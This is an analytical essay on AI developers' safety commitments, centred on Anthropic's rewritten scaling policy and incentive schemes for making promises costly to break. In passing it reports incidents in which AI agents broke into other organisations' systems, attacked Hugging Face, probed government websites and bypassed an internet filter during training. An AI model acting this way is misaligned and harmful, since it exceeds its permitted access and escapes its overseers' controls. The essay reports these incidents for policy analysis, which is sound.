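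Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear gain, better resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic's researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required models to resist jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. Other staff then had to build the filters into a live service, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and persuade partner companies to use them too. Many of these people had other priorities. The policy gave them a common goal that leadership had publicly endorsed, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without something like it. He isn't sure the result justified the effort.

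Publishing a report on the ASL-3 safeguards also helped. When someone proposed changing the filters, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. The mild embarrassment this would cause discouraged changes that raised risk, but it did not rule any out.

He thinks the policy worked less well on security. It led Anthropic to put a lot of work into a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

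The higher safety levels caused the most trouble. Anthropic hadn't defined them in detail, but staff understood them to require protection against thieves backed by governments. The company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting similar delays. The research organisation RAND, which grades security on a five-level scale, had written that its top level wasn't yet achievable.

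So if Anthropic had decided that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he thought the pressure was bad for its assessment of risk.

### How a costly trigger affects the judgement

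Suppose a halt would cost a company $10 billion, and it would lose $20 billion in reputation if outsiders proved that it had wrongly placed a model below the threshold. If the evidence is so unclear that outsiders could prove this only one time in ten, the wrong judgement costs $2 billion on average, which is $8 billion less than the halt. In general, the company gains by admitting that a model has crossed the threshold only if *H* < *qR*, where *H* is the cost of the halt, *R* is the loss of reputation and *q* is the chance that outsiders can prove the mistake. In this example, *q* would have to be more than one half.

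If crossing the threshold meant only writing a report and answering awkward questions, at a cost of $1 billion, the company would do better to admit it even at one chance in ten. This is the reasoning behind Risk Reports, which Karnofsky expects to be more honest because no particular conclusion forces a halt. Pressure to avoid a halt can affect even an honest company if its staff read ambiguous results in the convenient direction.

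The results are often ambiguous. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky once imagined that a company would visibly cross a line early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to persuade governments to act. He now expects a long period in which developers can't prove either that their models are dangerous or that they are safe.

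The ASL-3 decision also shows that Anthropic could apply a trigger even when doing so was inconvenient. But by then it could meet the ASL-3 standard, so admitting the risk didn't mean it had to pause. Nobody outside the company has seen how it would have judged a model whose safeguards were years away.

The duty to halt can't be the only reason that thresholds move, either. Since February, crossing one has forced Anthropic to stop only where it still promises to delay, yet it rewrote the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress were running out. Anthropic says it wants to detect self-reinforcing acceleration, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".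 That is a plausible reason, but the narrower definition would also spare the company some obligations, such as outside review of heavily redacted reports.

### What the critics said

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that hosts discussion of AI safety. He replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold it to account if it broke the policy. He excluded Karnofsky from this complaint, since Karnofsky's own remarks had been consistent. Habryka argued that a company that can change a commitment at any time hasn't committed itself to anything, and that Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal plan published for openness.

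Habryka had criticised an earlier defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger answered that the text did state when Anthropic would pause. He said he had always argued that such policies would work by becoming law, and that he now thought they were extremely unlikely to become law.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise. He knew of almost nobody who wanted a senseless pause just because the company had once promised one. But he thought people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic had benefited from that. Another critic claimed that some people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it. Habryka's conversations are fairly specific, but the public can't check them.

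Karnofsky had always expected to revise the first version heavily. He was frustrated that many people saw any loosening as dishonourable, and wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design if he had foreseen this. Mowshowitz replied that the anger was what enforced the promise. Anthropic had no fine or deposit at stake, so it had little to lose by breaking its word except the good opinion of people like him.

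Karnofsky's remark is the most direct evidence so far that reputational penalties can lead developers to promise less, because he helped to design Anthropic's promise. But it is only his account of what he would have done, and he wrote it when he had reason to make the first version sound provisional. If he had foreseen the anger and asked for less, Anthropic might never have made the effort on jailbreaks that he praises.

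The promise did constrain Anthropic for a time, so the critics go slightly too far if they mean that it never bound the company. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, during which the old text still influenced what staff built. That constraint mattered somewhat in an industry where a lead lasts a few months, but it depended on Anthropic's own procedures and on how much its leaders minded criticism. The four later revisions took less than five months in total, although they were much smaller.

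### The three options

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but rivals would then have pulled ahead, and the company believed that this would have ended its safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, but came to prefer this last option because they thought it was better to be honest than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

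Their view depends on how much safety they thought the promise provided. They already considered a pause unlikely, and the escape clause made the promise conditional. An ambitious promise that a company has almost no chance of keeping provides almost no safety, so little is lost when the company withdraws it. Someone who had put the chance of a pause at one in three would see a much larger loss.

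They still saw drawbacks. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger in a way that a Risk Report isn't, and other developers may copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

Karnofsky also considered writing the new policy but not adopting it until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He rejected this because staff would have had two incompatible plans for reducing risk. He also thought using the clause while the evidence was unclear would alarm nobody, and would teach other developers that they could drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

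Anthropic could also have made the new promises stronger. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum staff or budget for the roadmap's safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. None of these would have required a pause, and outsiders could have checked them more easily than a judgement about risk.

The early evidence on the roadmap is encouraging but thin. In February, Anthropic set itself a January 2027 deadline for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, with only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October. As with Tesco's emissions target, early success could mean hard work or an easy goal, and here the company also ran the comparison itself.

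### Breach, competition or safeguards that weren't possible

The threat of a fine didn't start the change. Karnofsky began pushing for it seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and by the time the law took effect, Anthropic had named a different document as its compliance framework. The law may have made it easier for Anthropic to complete the change, since it had a separate document for its legal promises, but no public account mentions this.

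Anthropic's concern for its reputation explains when it changed the policy better than why. Karnofsky wanted to revise the policy well before Anthropic reached the next threshold, partly because a last-minute change would have looked much worse. The firm in the earlier model also lowered its promise before it had to keep it. If its reputation had not been at stake, Anthropic could have left the old text in place and ignored it.

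Anthropic's official reason is competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would no longer be able to do safety research. Karnofsky added that some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and from October 2024 the escape clause covered exactly this problem. The company also conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen".

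Still, the parts of the promise that Anthropic kept suggest that competition mattered. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are equally careful, which is when delaying would harm it least. In November 2026 it said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, it also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic means both, it will accept a delay at least four times as long when its rivals must wait too.

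Difficulty also mattered, because Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and withdrew its commitment to those it didn't know how to build. If it could have protected its model weights from governments by 2027 at a reasonable price, it would have had no reason to fear a pause, however many rivals it had.

The difficulty made a halt likely, and competition meant a halt would hurt the company. Anthropic seems to have dropped the promise more because of the harm from keeping it than because of the penalty for breaking it. Its reputation mainly influenced how it dropped the promise, leading it to rewrite the promise openly and in advance. Canada's early exit from the Kyoto Protocol was similar. However, the evidence for this account comes mostly from Anthropic, and a simpler commercial motive would fit many of the same facts. The company was growing fast, and it sold shares to the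 public nine months later.

### Whether any written promise required the 2026 pauses

Both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some work in the months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that the promise was not the only thing restraining Anthropic.

Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model from February, the month it dropped the promise, to June. According to Tech Trenches, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later estimated that the delay had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. In August the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. These steps followed incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

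The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the August pause. Its remaining promises to delay apply only once Anthropic has declared a model "highly capable", and it doesn't appear to have done so. The old version probably wouldn't have required the pause either, because it tied halts to what a model could do, not to accidents.

OpenAI's case is less clear because its voluntary Preparedness Framework still contained a promise to halt at the "Critical" level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at that level, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back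 its largest planned training run until 28 August. It classified Astra as "Critical" on 1 September and began to release it two days later.

OpenAI's pause in early August resembles what it had promised for "Critical" models, so the company may have been keeping a voluntary promise that it could have broken without being fined. But it had also just discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which would have been reason enough to stop. It restarted its largest run before it formally classified the model, so the promise may not have been in force during the pause. Even if it was, OpenAI could have restarted without breaking it if it had finished specifying its safeguards by then.

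OpenAI paused work in September because an agent in training got past an internet filter on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press also linked the pause to earlier incidents, when agents probed American government websites. OpenAI's promise to halt concerned a model's abilities, so an escape alone wouldn't have triggered it. But Astra was by then officially "Critical", and someone could argue that the escape showed the safeguards weren't good enough. OpenAI's compliance document contained no stated duty to halt.

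These pauses are evidence that a company may stop without a written promise, at least when its models have just done something alarming and the public is paying attention. Anthropic's old promise was meant for a harder case, in which tests suggested a danger but nothing had yet gone wrong.

Anthropic's next delay came closer to that case. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that on 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay, from November to January, in the early training of the company's next model. The company wanted the time to improve its security and its work on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The delay was partly meant to protect model weights from theft, which was one of the main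 things the old policy would have required at higher capability levels. But Anthropic chose a delay of six weeks, while Karnofsky had feared that the old policy might require one of years.

Outsiders can't easily check how much the company gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date or will see when training begins, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Two updated models came out on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That legal risk made Anthropic's account more credible than its safety policy could.

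In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, could find no explanation of why Amodei thought he would realise this in time, or would then stop. Amodei's sentence includes no capability, test or date that would trigger the halt, so an outsider could show he had broken his word only by proving what he believed.

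## Ways to keep promises demanding while making breach costly

Amodei's promise to stop doesn't specify a test that would trigger it, and fining Anthropic for breaking the promise would only give the company another reason to leave the test out. But a government could also pay developers for ambitious promises, set a legal minimum, limit fines to failures that outsiders can check, or make promises harder to abandon.

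### Paying for ambition

Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for beating their production targets, which gave them a reason to persuade planners that their factories could make very little. In 1971 the government introduced a bonus that also depended on how high a target the manager chose. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the American economist Martin Weitzman worked out how managers would respond.

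Suppose a factory manager earns 2 points for each unit he promises and 1 point for each unit he makes beyond that, and loses 4 points for each unit he falls short. If he is sure the factory can make 10 units, he scores 20 by promising 10. Promising 7 would earn him 14 points plus 3 for the extra units, or 17. Promising 13 would earn 26 minus 12, or 14. He does best by promising what he expects to deliver.

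Suppose he isn't sure what the factory can make and is considering promising one more unit. If the factory makes that unit, he earns 2 points for it instead of 1, a gain of 1. If it doesn't, he earns 2 for the promise and loses 4 for the missing unit, a net loss of 2. He therefore raises his promise only while he is more than twice as likely to make the next unit as to miss it, and stops at the level he will miss one time in three. In general, he picks the promise he will keep with probability *(γ − β)/(γ − α)*, where *β* is the reward for a promised unit, *α* the reward for an extra unit and *γ* the penalty for a missing one.

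Suppose the factory's output is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 16 units. With these rates the manager promises 8. If the penalty rises to 7, he promises 6, which he will miss only one time in six. If the penalty stays at 4 but the reward for promising rises to 3, he promises 12. If all three rates double, he still promises 8, though he stands to gain or lose twice as much. So a heavier penalty needn't lower promises if the rewards rise with it. If he earns nothing for promising, he promises the minimum, because a higher promise can only lose him points.

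The manager may also be able to fix a shortfall. If he can make up each missing unit with overtime that is as bad for him as losing 3 points, he will do that rather than lose 4. He then always keeps his promise, and he promises 10 instead of 8. Raising the penalty from 4 to 7 doesn't change his promise, because he never incurs the penalty. A heavy penalty lowers promises mainly when the promiser has no practical way to fix a shortfall. Anthropic had no practical fix for shortfalls in protecting its models from hostile governments, but it did have one for its filters against jailbreaks.

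AI developers now earn most of the credit from their voluntary policies but risk the fine on their compliance documents. Weitzman's scheme would attach the reward and the penalty to the same promise.

Weitzman also argued that the reward for a promised unit should match its value to people who can plan around it, the reward for an extra unit should match its value when it comes unexpectedly, and the penalty should match the damage when others are caught short. Soviet planners had good reason to pay more for promised steel, since other factories were waiting for it. But an unannounced safeguard probably protects the public almost as well as a promised one. If so, the reward for it should be nearly as large. If that reward were 1.9 points instead of 1, the manager would make a promise he could keep 95% of the time and often exceed it. Cautious promises would then do little harm, except where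 a customer or a rival needs to know in advance what a developer will do.

### The British regulator's menu

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has tried a similar scheme with companies that run gas pipes and power lines. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem decides how much they can collect from customers. It asks each company to forecast its costs, and a company that forecasts high may be allowed to charge more. A low forecast is like an ambitious promise. Between 2005 and 2021, Ofgem offered companies a menu of terms. A company that chose a lower forecast received a larger payment at the start and kept a larger share of any savings, but also bore a larger share of any overspending.

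Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) shows the menu for transmission companies. The table gives a company's gain or loss, in millions of pounds, if Ofgem estimates the company's costs at £100 million.

| Company's forecast | It spends £100m | It spends £110m | It spends £120m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | 2.50 | −2.50 | −7.50 |
| £110m | 2.38 | −2.38 | −7.13 |
| £120m | 2.00 | −2.50 | −7.00 |
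| £140m | 0.50 | −3.50 | −7.50 |

Under the menu, a company did best by forecasting what it expected to spend, but the penalty for exaggerating was very small. A company that expected to spend £100 million and forecast £120 million would lose only £0.5 million. Ofgem relied partly on the companies for information about costs, and if the inflated forecast led Ofgem to raise its own estimate by £1 million, the company would gain slightly overall.

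Ofgem reported in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2019) that companies had systematically forecast more than they spent, and it replaced the menu. Some of the gap may have been real savings. One company thought the menu had still been better than no incentive, and others said it would have worked better if Ofgem had shown it to them earlier. Ofgem had sketched a sharper version in 2018, in which the same exaggeration would have cost £2 million, but it chose a different scheme.

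*Electricity distribution*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes how the energy supplier British Gas appealed against the way Ofgem had adjusted the menu's rewards and penalties. The appeal body partly agreed, which cut the revenue that the network companies could collect by about £105 million. That was less than 0.4% of the total, but a menu for AI developers would probably attract similar challenges.

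The replacement scheme rewarded or penalised companies by up to 2% of their allowed spending, based on their business plans. According to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024), National Grid's electricity transmission business lost £64.1 million, five companies received rewards of up to £21.8 million, and two received nothing. Ofgem also paid for promises that went beyond a company's normal work, which was the closest it came to rewarding ambition in anything other than cost. It dropped those payments after respondents complained that the payments took a lot of work and brought customers little benefit.

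Ofgem still rewards ambitious commitments. It scored the "ambition and credibility" of each company's commitments for April 2026 to March 2031, the period covered by its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025). A company could gain or lose up to 0.13 percentage points of return on its shareholders' equity. Ofgem said it would reward a commitment only if the company had a credible plan for delivering it, so an ambitious promise alone wouldn't earn the money.

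Ofgem is also trying to rely less on what companies say about themselves. Oxera's *Ofgem’s RIIO-ED3 SSMD* explains that local electricity networks will have to base their 2028 to 2033 plans on a common set of regional demand forecasts, published in January 2026, and that an outside body will check how each company applies them. A menu for AI developers would need a similar outside estimate, because otherwise each developer would influence the baseline that decides its reward.

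### Who would pay developers, and for what

Customers fund Ofgem's rewards through their energy bills, but no regulator sets AI developers' revenue. A government could instead pay through its own contracts, for example by offering higher prices to developers that make more demanding promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a step in this direction, calling on governments to require outside audits before they buy AI services for uses such as health and defence. But a government would have to pay a lot to influence the largest developers. A bonus of $200 million would equal about a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 rate.

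Penalties could also fund the rewards, as one respondent suggested to Ofgem. When Ofgem proposed that companies compete for a shared pot, most objected that they couldn't predict their reward and would have less reason to work together. A shared pot might also discourage AI developers from warning each other about security flaws. There are only a few developers, so if each promised little and kept its word, there would be no penalties to share out.

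Measurement may be harder than funding. The scheme needs a number that a developer can promise and someone else can check. For example, the developer might promise that skilled outsiders will need at least 100 hours to find a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests. It could game this target by training the model to resist the particular methods those outsiders use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors keep their tests private and that companies agree not to train on them. That would help, but the developer might still neglect dangers that nobody thought to measure.

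A developer could also hold back to avoid a harder target later. Planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, which Weitzman called the ratchet principle, so a manager who did conspicuously well could expect a harder target. A developer that can already reach 150 hours might promise 100 and deliver 105, in case regulators treat 150 as the new starting point. The Soviet reform weakened this motive by fixing the terms for five years, but didn't remove it. Weitzman left the problem out of his mathematics because it was "very messy". Snowberger (1977) began to analyse it with a two-period version in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*.

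There is also little evidence that the Soviet scheme worked. Weitzman had only scattered reports, some of which suggested that enterprises didn't understand it. The theory is still useful because it explains why a fine without a reward leads developers to promise little, and how the size of the reward could offset this.

### A minimum set by law

A legal minimum on what developers promise requires no payment, and a fine can't push promises below it. Amador and colleagues' work on savings would support this arrangement.

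The forfeit still has to be large enough to enforce the minimum. The firm in the earlier model, whose cost per level was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, always kept a promise of up to half its forfeit. If the law made that firm promise at least 6, it would always deliver 6 with a forfeit of 13. With a forfeit of 4, it would keep the promise only a third of the time and deliver 2 on average, the same as if it had promised 2.

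American states have mostly required developers to have a safety framework but let them decide what it contains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, compared state laws and bills with international rules up to June 2026. All of them required or called for a safety framework, publication of at least part of it, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks. The states differed on whether a developer must let an outsider check its work.

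| State law or bill | Outside audit | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used one | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, on similar terms | Signed |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Optional, on similar terms | Under discussion |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Approved |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Required | Not close to approval |

The Illinois duty sets a minimum, because a developer can't avoid it by writing that it seldom uses outside assessors. Legislators removed similar duties from SB 53 and, after fierce opposition, from New York's act. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included this requirement.

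CSIS concluded that the strictest bills had failed, while those that resembled what companies already did had become law. Legal minimums are therefore also subject to the pressure to promise less, since developers can lobby legislators to lower them before they pass. Once a minimum is law, developers have less influence over it than over their own policies, which they can rewrite at any time.

A developer could also ask Congress to replace the state laws with a weaker one. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state rules. Government testers would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that the plan relied on tests, definitions and certified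 assessors that didn't yet exist. If Congress overrode the state laws before these were ready, developers could for a time face no working state or federal law. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

The missing tests make it hard to set a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. Lawmakers can require an audit without knowing which safeguards work, but they can't sensibly require that a model resist jailbreaks for 100 hours unless they know how to measure that and whether 100 is enough. Brundage and colleagues note that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. A law that named particular safeguards might force developers to maintain them after better ones had appeared.

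An audit duty is weak if auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, because a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also compare the company's practices with regulations and industry best practice. They warn that companies may shop around for a lenient auditor if standards are too flexible, and that audits may become box-ticking if standards are too rigid. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

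Economic theory gives some support to minimum safety standards. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The company may spend too little on safety because those firms keep some of the benefit. A minimum standard raised safety spending in his model, though a strict one cut profits and might drive the company out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could lower safety spending. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's omission of competition and price bargaining. He studied everyday errors, such as a travel agent's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excluded catastrophic risks. Companies bear a much smaller share of the harm from catastrophes, so the case for a minimum standard may be stronger there than his model suggests.

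### Fining missed steps and leaving hard goals alone

Lawmakers could limit fines to missed steps that anyone can verify, such as publishing a risk report by a set date, letting auditors in, or keeping a stated number of people on safety work. A developer could then set harder goals, such as preventing all serious jailbreaks, without risking a fine for falling short. Anthropic already describes the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments", though it chose those goals itself and no law prescribes the steps towards them.

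Ofgem similarly assesses whether a company's business plan is complete separately from the plan's quality and ambition. It fines the company 0.2 percentage points of its return on equity for leaving out any required item, and it judges each item only as present or missing. Previously it judged completeness and quality together, which made the result more subjective. A company can avoid the fine by including every item, however weak the content, so this kind of penalty can make plans complete but does little to improve their quality.

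The argument for leaving the goals unpenalised resembles an argument for safe harbours, rules that protect people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers. An auditor might avoid the riskiest models for fear that a company will sue over a critical report, and a researcher who tests a model's safeguards may lose their account. The protection would apply only to people who tested in good faith, reported problems responsibly and didn't misuse what they learned. In a dispute, someone would decide afterwards whether they had met these conditions.

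Brundage and colleagues don't propose the same protection for developers, but their reasoning partly applies to them. A developer that fears a fine for missing an ambitious goal may not publish the goal, just as an auditor who fears a lawsuit may not take the job. Under a conditional protection, a developer that misses a published goal might pay no fine if it completed the agreed steps, reported the miss promptly and let auditors see why. The forecasting evidence is somewhat encouraging, since high-technology firms published more forecasts after Congress gave them this sort of protection in 1995.

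The main danger is what Brundage and colleagues call a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm. A developer could complete every step, release a dangerous model and cite its paperwork as a defence. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting the developer from fines for missing a goal but not from lawsuits over harm. OpenAI's federal proposal also rejects a blanket safe harbour for severe harms, although the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the proposal states this as a single principle and leaves the standard to others.

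Developers could also satisfy the steps without doing the work. A company that has to keep 100 people on safety could give safety titles to engineers who already work on product quality. One that has to publish a report could leave out the important parts. And if the fine covers only the steps, developers might put less effort into open-ended searches for danger, as expected from Bernheim and Whinston's argument.

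Audit access seems less prone to this problem, because it helps outsiders judge the goals as well. In the earlier example, a halt would cost the company $10 billion and a proven misjudgement $20 billion. If auditors raised the chance of proof from one in ten to six in ten, a misjudgement would cost $12 billion on average, so the company would do better to halt.

On the same figures, the company would gain $8 billion by keeping auditors out. Without them, a wrong judgement costs it $2 billion on average, and with them it has to halt at a cost of $10 billion. It would therefore pay a fine of up to $8 billion to avoid the audit, and a fine of $1 million would not deter it. But outsiders can see a refusal much more easily than a misjudged test result, and customers could assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do when a seller says nothing.

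Audits can't yet provide that much certainty. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the first the peak of current practice in AI. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer may refuse to make a costly promise alone but accept it if its rivals do the same. Suppose there are five developers, and a safeguard costs each one 3 to adopt. Each adoption is worth 1 to every developer, because a disaster at any company would bring restrictions on all of them. A developer that adopts the safeguard alone loses 2. If all five adopt it, each gains 2, which is 5 in benefits minus the cost of 3. Each could promise to adopt the safeguard on the condition that the others do too.

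Requiring fewer signatures to bring the promises into force makes the deal harder for one developer to block, but lets a developer benefit without adopting safeguards. If the promises bind only when all five developers have signed, nobody gains by staying out, because staying out cancels the deal. But one developer that doesn't care about the risk can then block it. If four signatures are enough, the fifth developer does better by staying out, since it gains 4 from the others' safeguards without adopting any itself. The four signers still gain 1 each.

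Treaties often work this way. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only after countries responsible for 55% of developed countries' 1990 emissions had ratified it. When the United States declined, the others could reach 55% only with Russia. By then Russia had negotiated a more generous allowance for the carbon its forests absorb, and it ratified in 2004. An AI developer whose signature was essential could likewise demand weaker terms. In the two-player race model described near the start, either player could veto the deal.

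Anthropic's position suggests that a conditional promise could be much more demanding than an unconditional one. Anthropic has promised to wait before using a new model to help build the next, and it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait at least four times as long. Such a law would have the same effect as a conditional promise without every developer having to sign, at least among companies subject to US law. A private agreement between competitors to delay their products might also break competition law.

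The easiest way for a developer to escape a conditional promise is to claim that a rival hasn't met the condition. Anthropic, for example, would have judged for itself whether a rival's conduct had triggered its old escape clause. The condition would be harder to abuse if an auditor with access to every signatory decided whether each had complied. The agreement could also say what happens after one breach. If a single violation frees everyone, a developer that wants to escape can just wait for the first one. Suspending the promise for only 30 days, or suspending only the safeguard the rival neglected, would give that developer less to gain.

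### Making it costly to weaken a promise

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publicly justifies the change. Lawmakers could fine the weakening as a breach, or keep the old promise binding for some time after the change. Otherwise a developer can withdraw a promise once it becomes expensive to keep, as the firm in the earlier model did.

But developers may not make a promise they can never lower. Suppose a promise earns a developer 6 a year in credit for five years. Keeping it will cost either 2 or 12 a year, with equal chances, and the developer learns which right after promising. If the cost is low, it gains 4 a year, or 20 in total. If the cost is high, it loses 6 for each year it has to keep the promise.

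| Rule for withdrawing the promise | Average gain from promising |
|---|---|
| At any time | 10 |
| One year's notice | 7 |
| Three years' notice | 1 |
| Never | −5 |

With three years' notice, the developer still makes the promise and keeps it for at least three years. If it can never withdraw, it doesn't promise. This assumes the fine is large enough to make the developer keep the promise during the notice period, when it would save 12 a year by stopping.

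The bottom row fits Karnofsky's remark that he would have asked for less if he had foreseen the anger over changes. A notice period could have let Anthropic loosen its policy without surprising anyone, while stopping it from doing so just before a release. After 1989, Michigan employers could withdraw promises of job security by giving notice.

Someone would have to decide what counts as weakening a promise. Anthropic's rewritten threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered smaller disasters than the old one, but a model had to do more to reach it. A developer could loosen its policy in an important way, tighten it in a trivial one, and call the change an improvement. It could also leave the promise alone and change how it measures the model, or move the demanding parts to another document, as OpenAI may have done in May 2026. The rule would therefore have to cover the tests and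 every published safety policy as well as the text of the promise, but that would give developers a reason to publish fewer details of their tests.

Fixed terms would avoid some of these arguments. A developer could set its promises for two years. It could strengthen them at any time during the term, but weaken them only in an emergency confirmed by an outside body. When the term ended, it could set new promises without penalty. As with the five-year terms in the Soviet scheme, the developer would know that delivering more than it promised wouldn't immediately raise what it owed. But it would also have an incentive to schedule its riskiest releases for just after a term ended, so regulators might have to stagger the dates or make the old promises cover any model whose training began under them.
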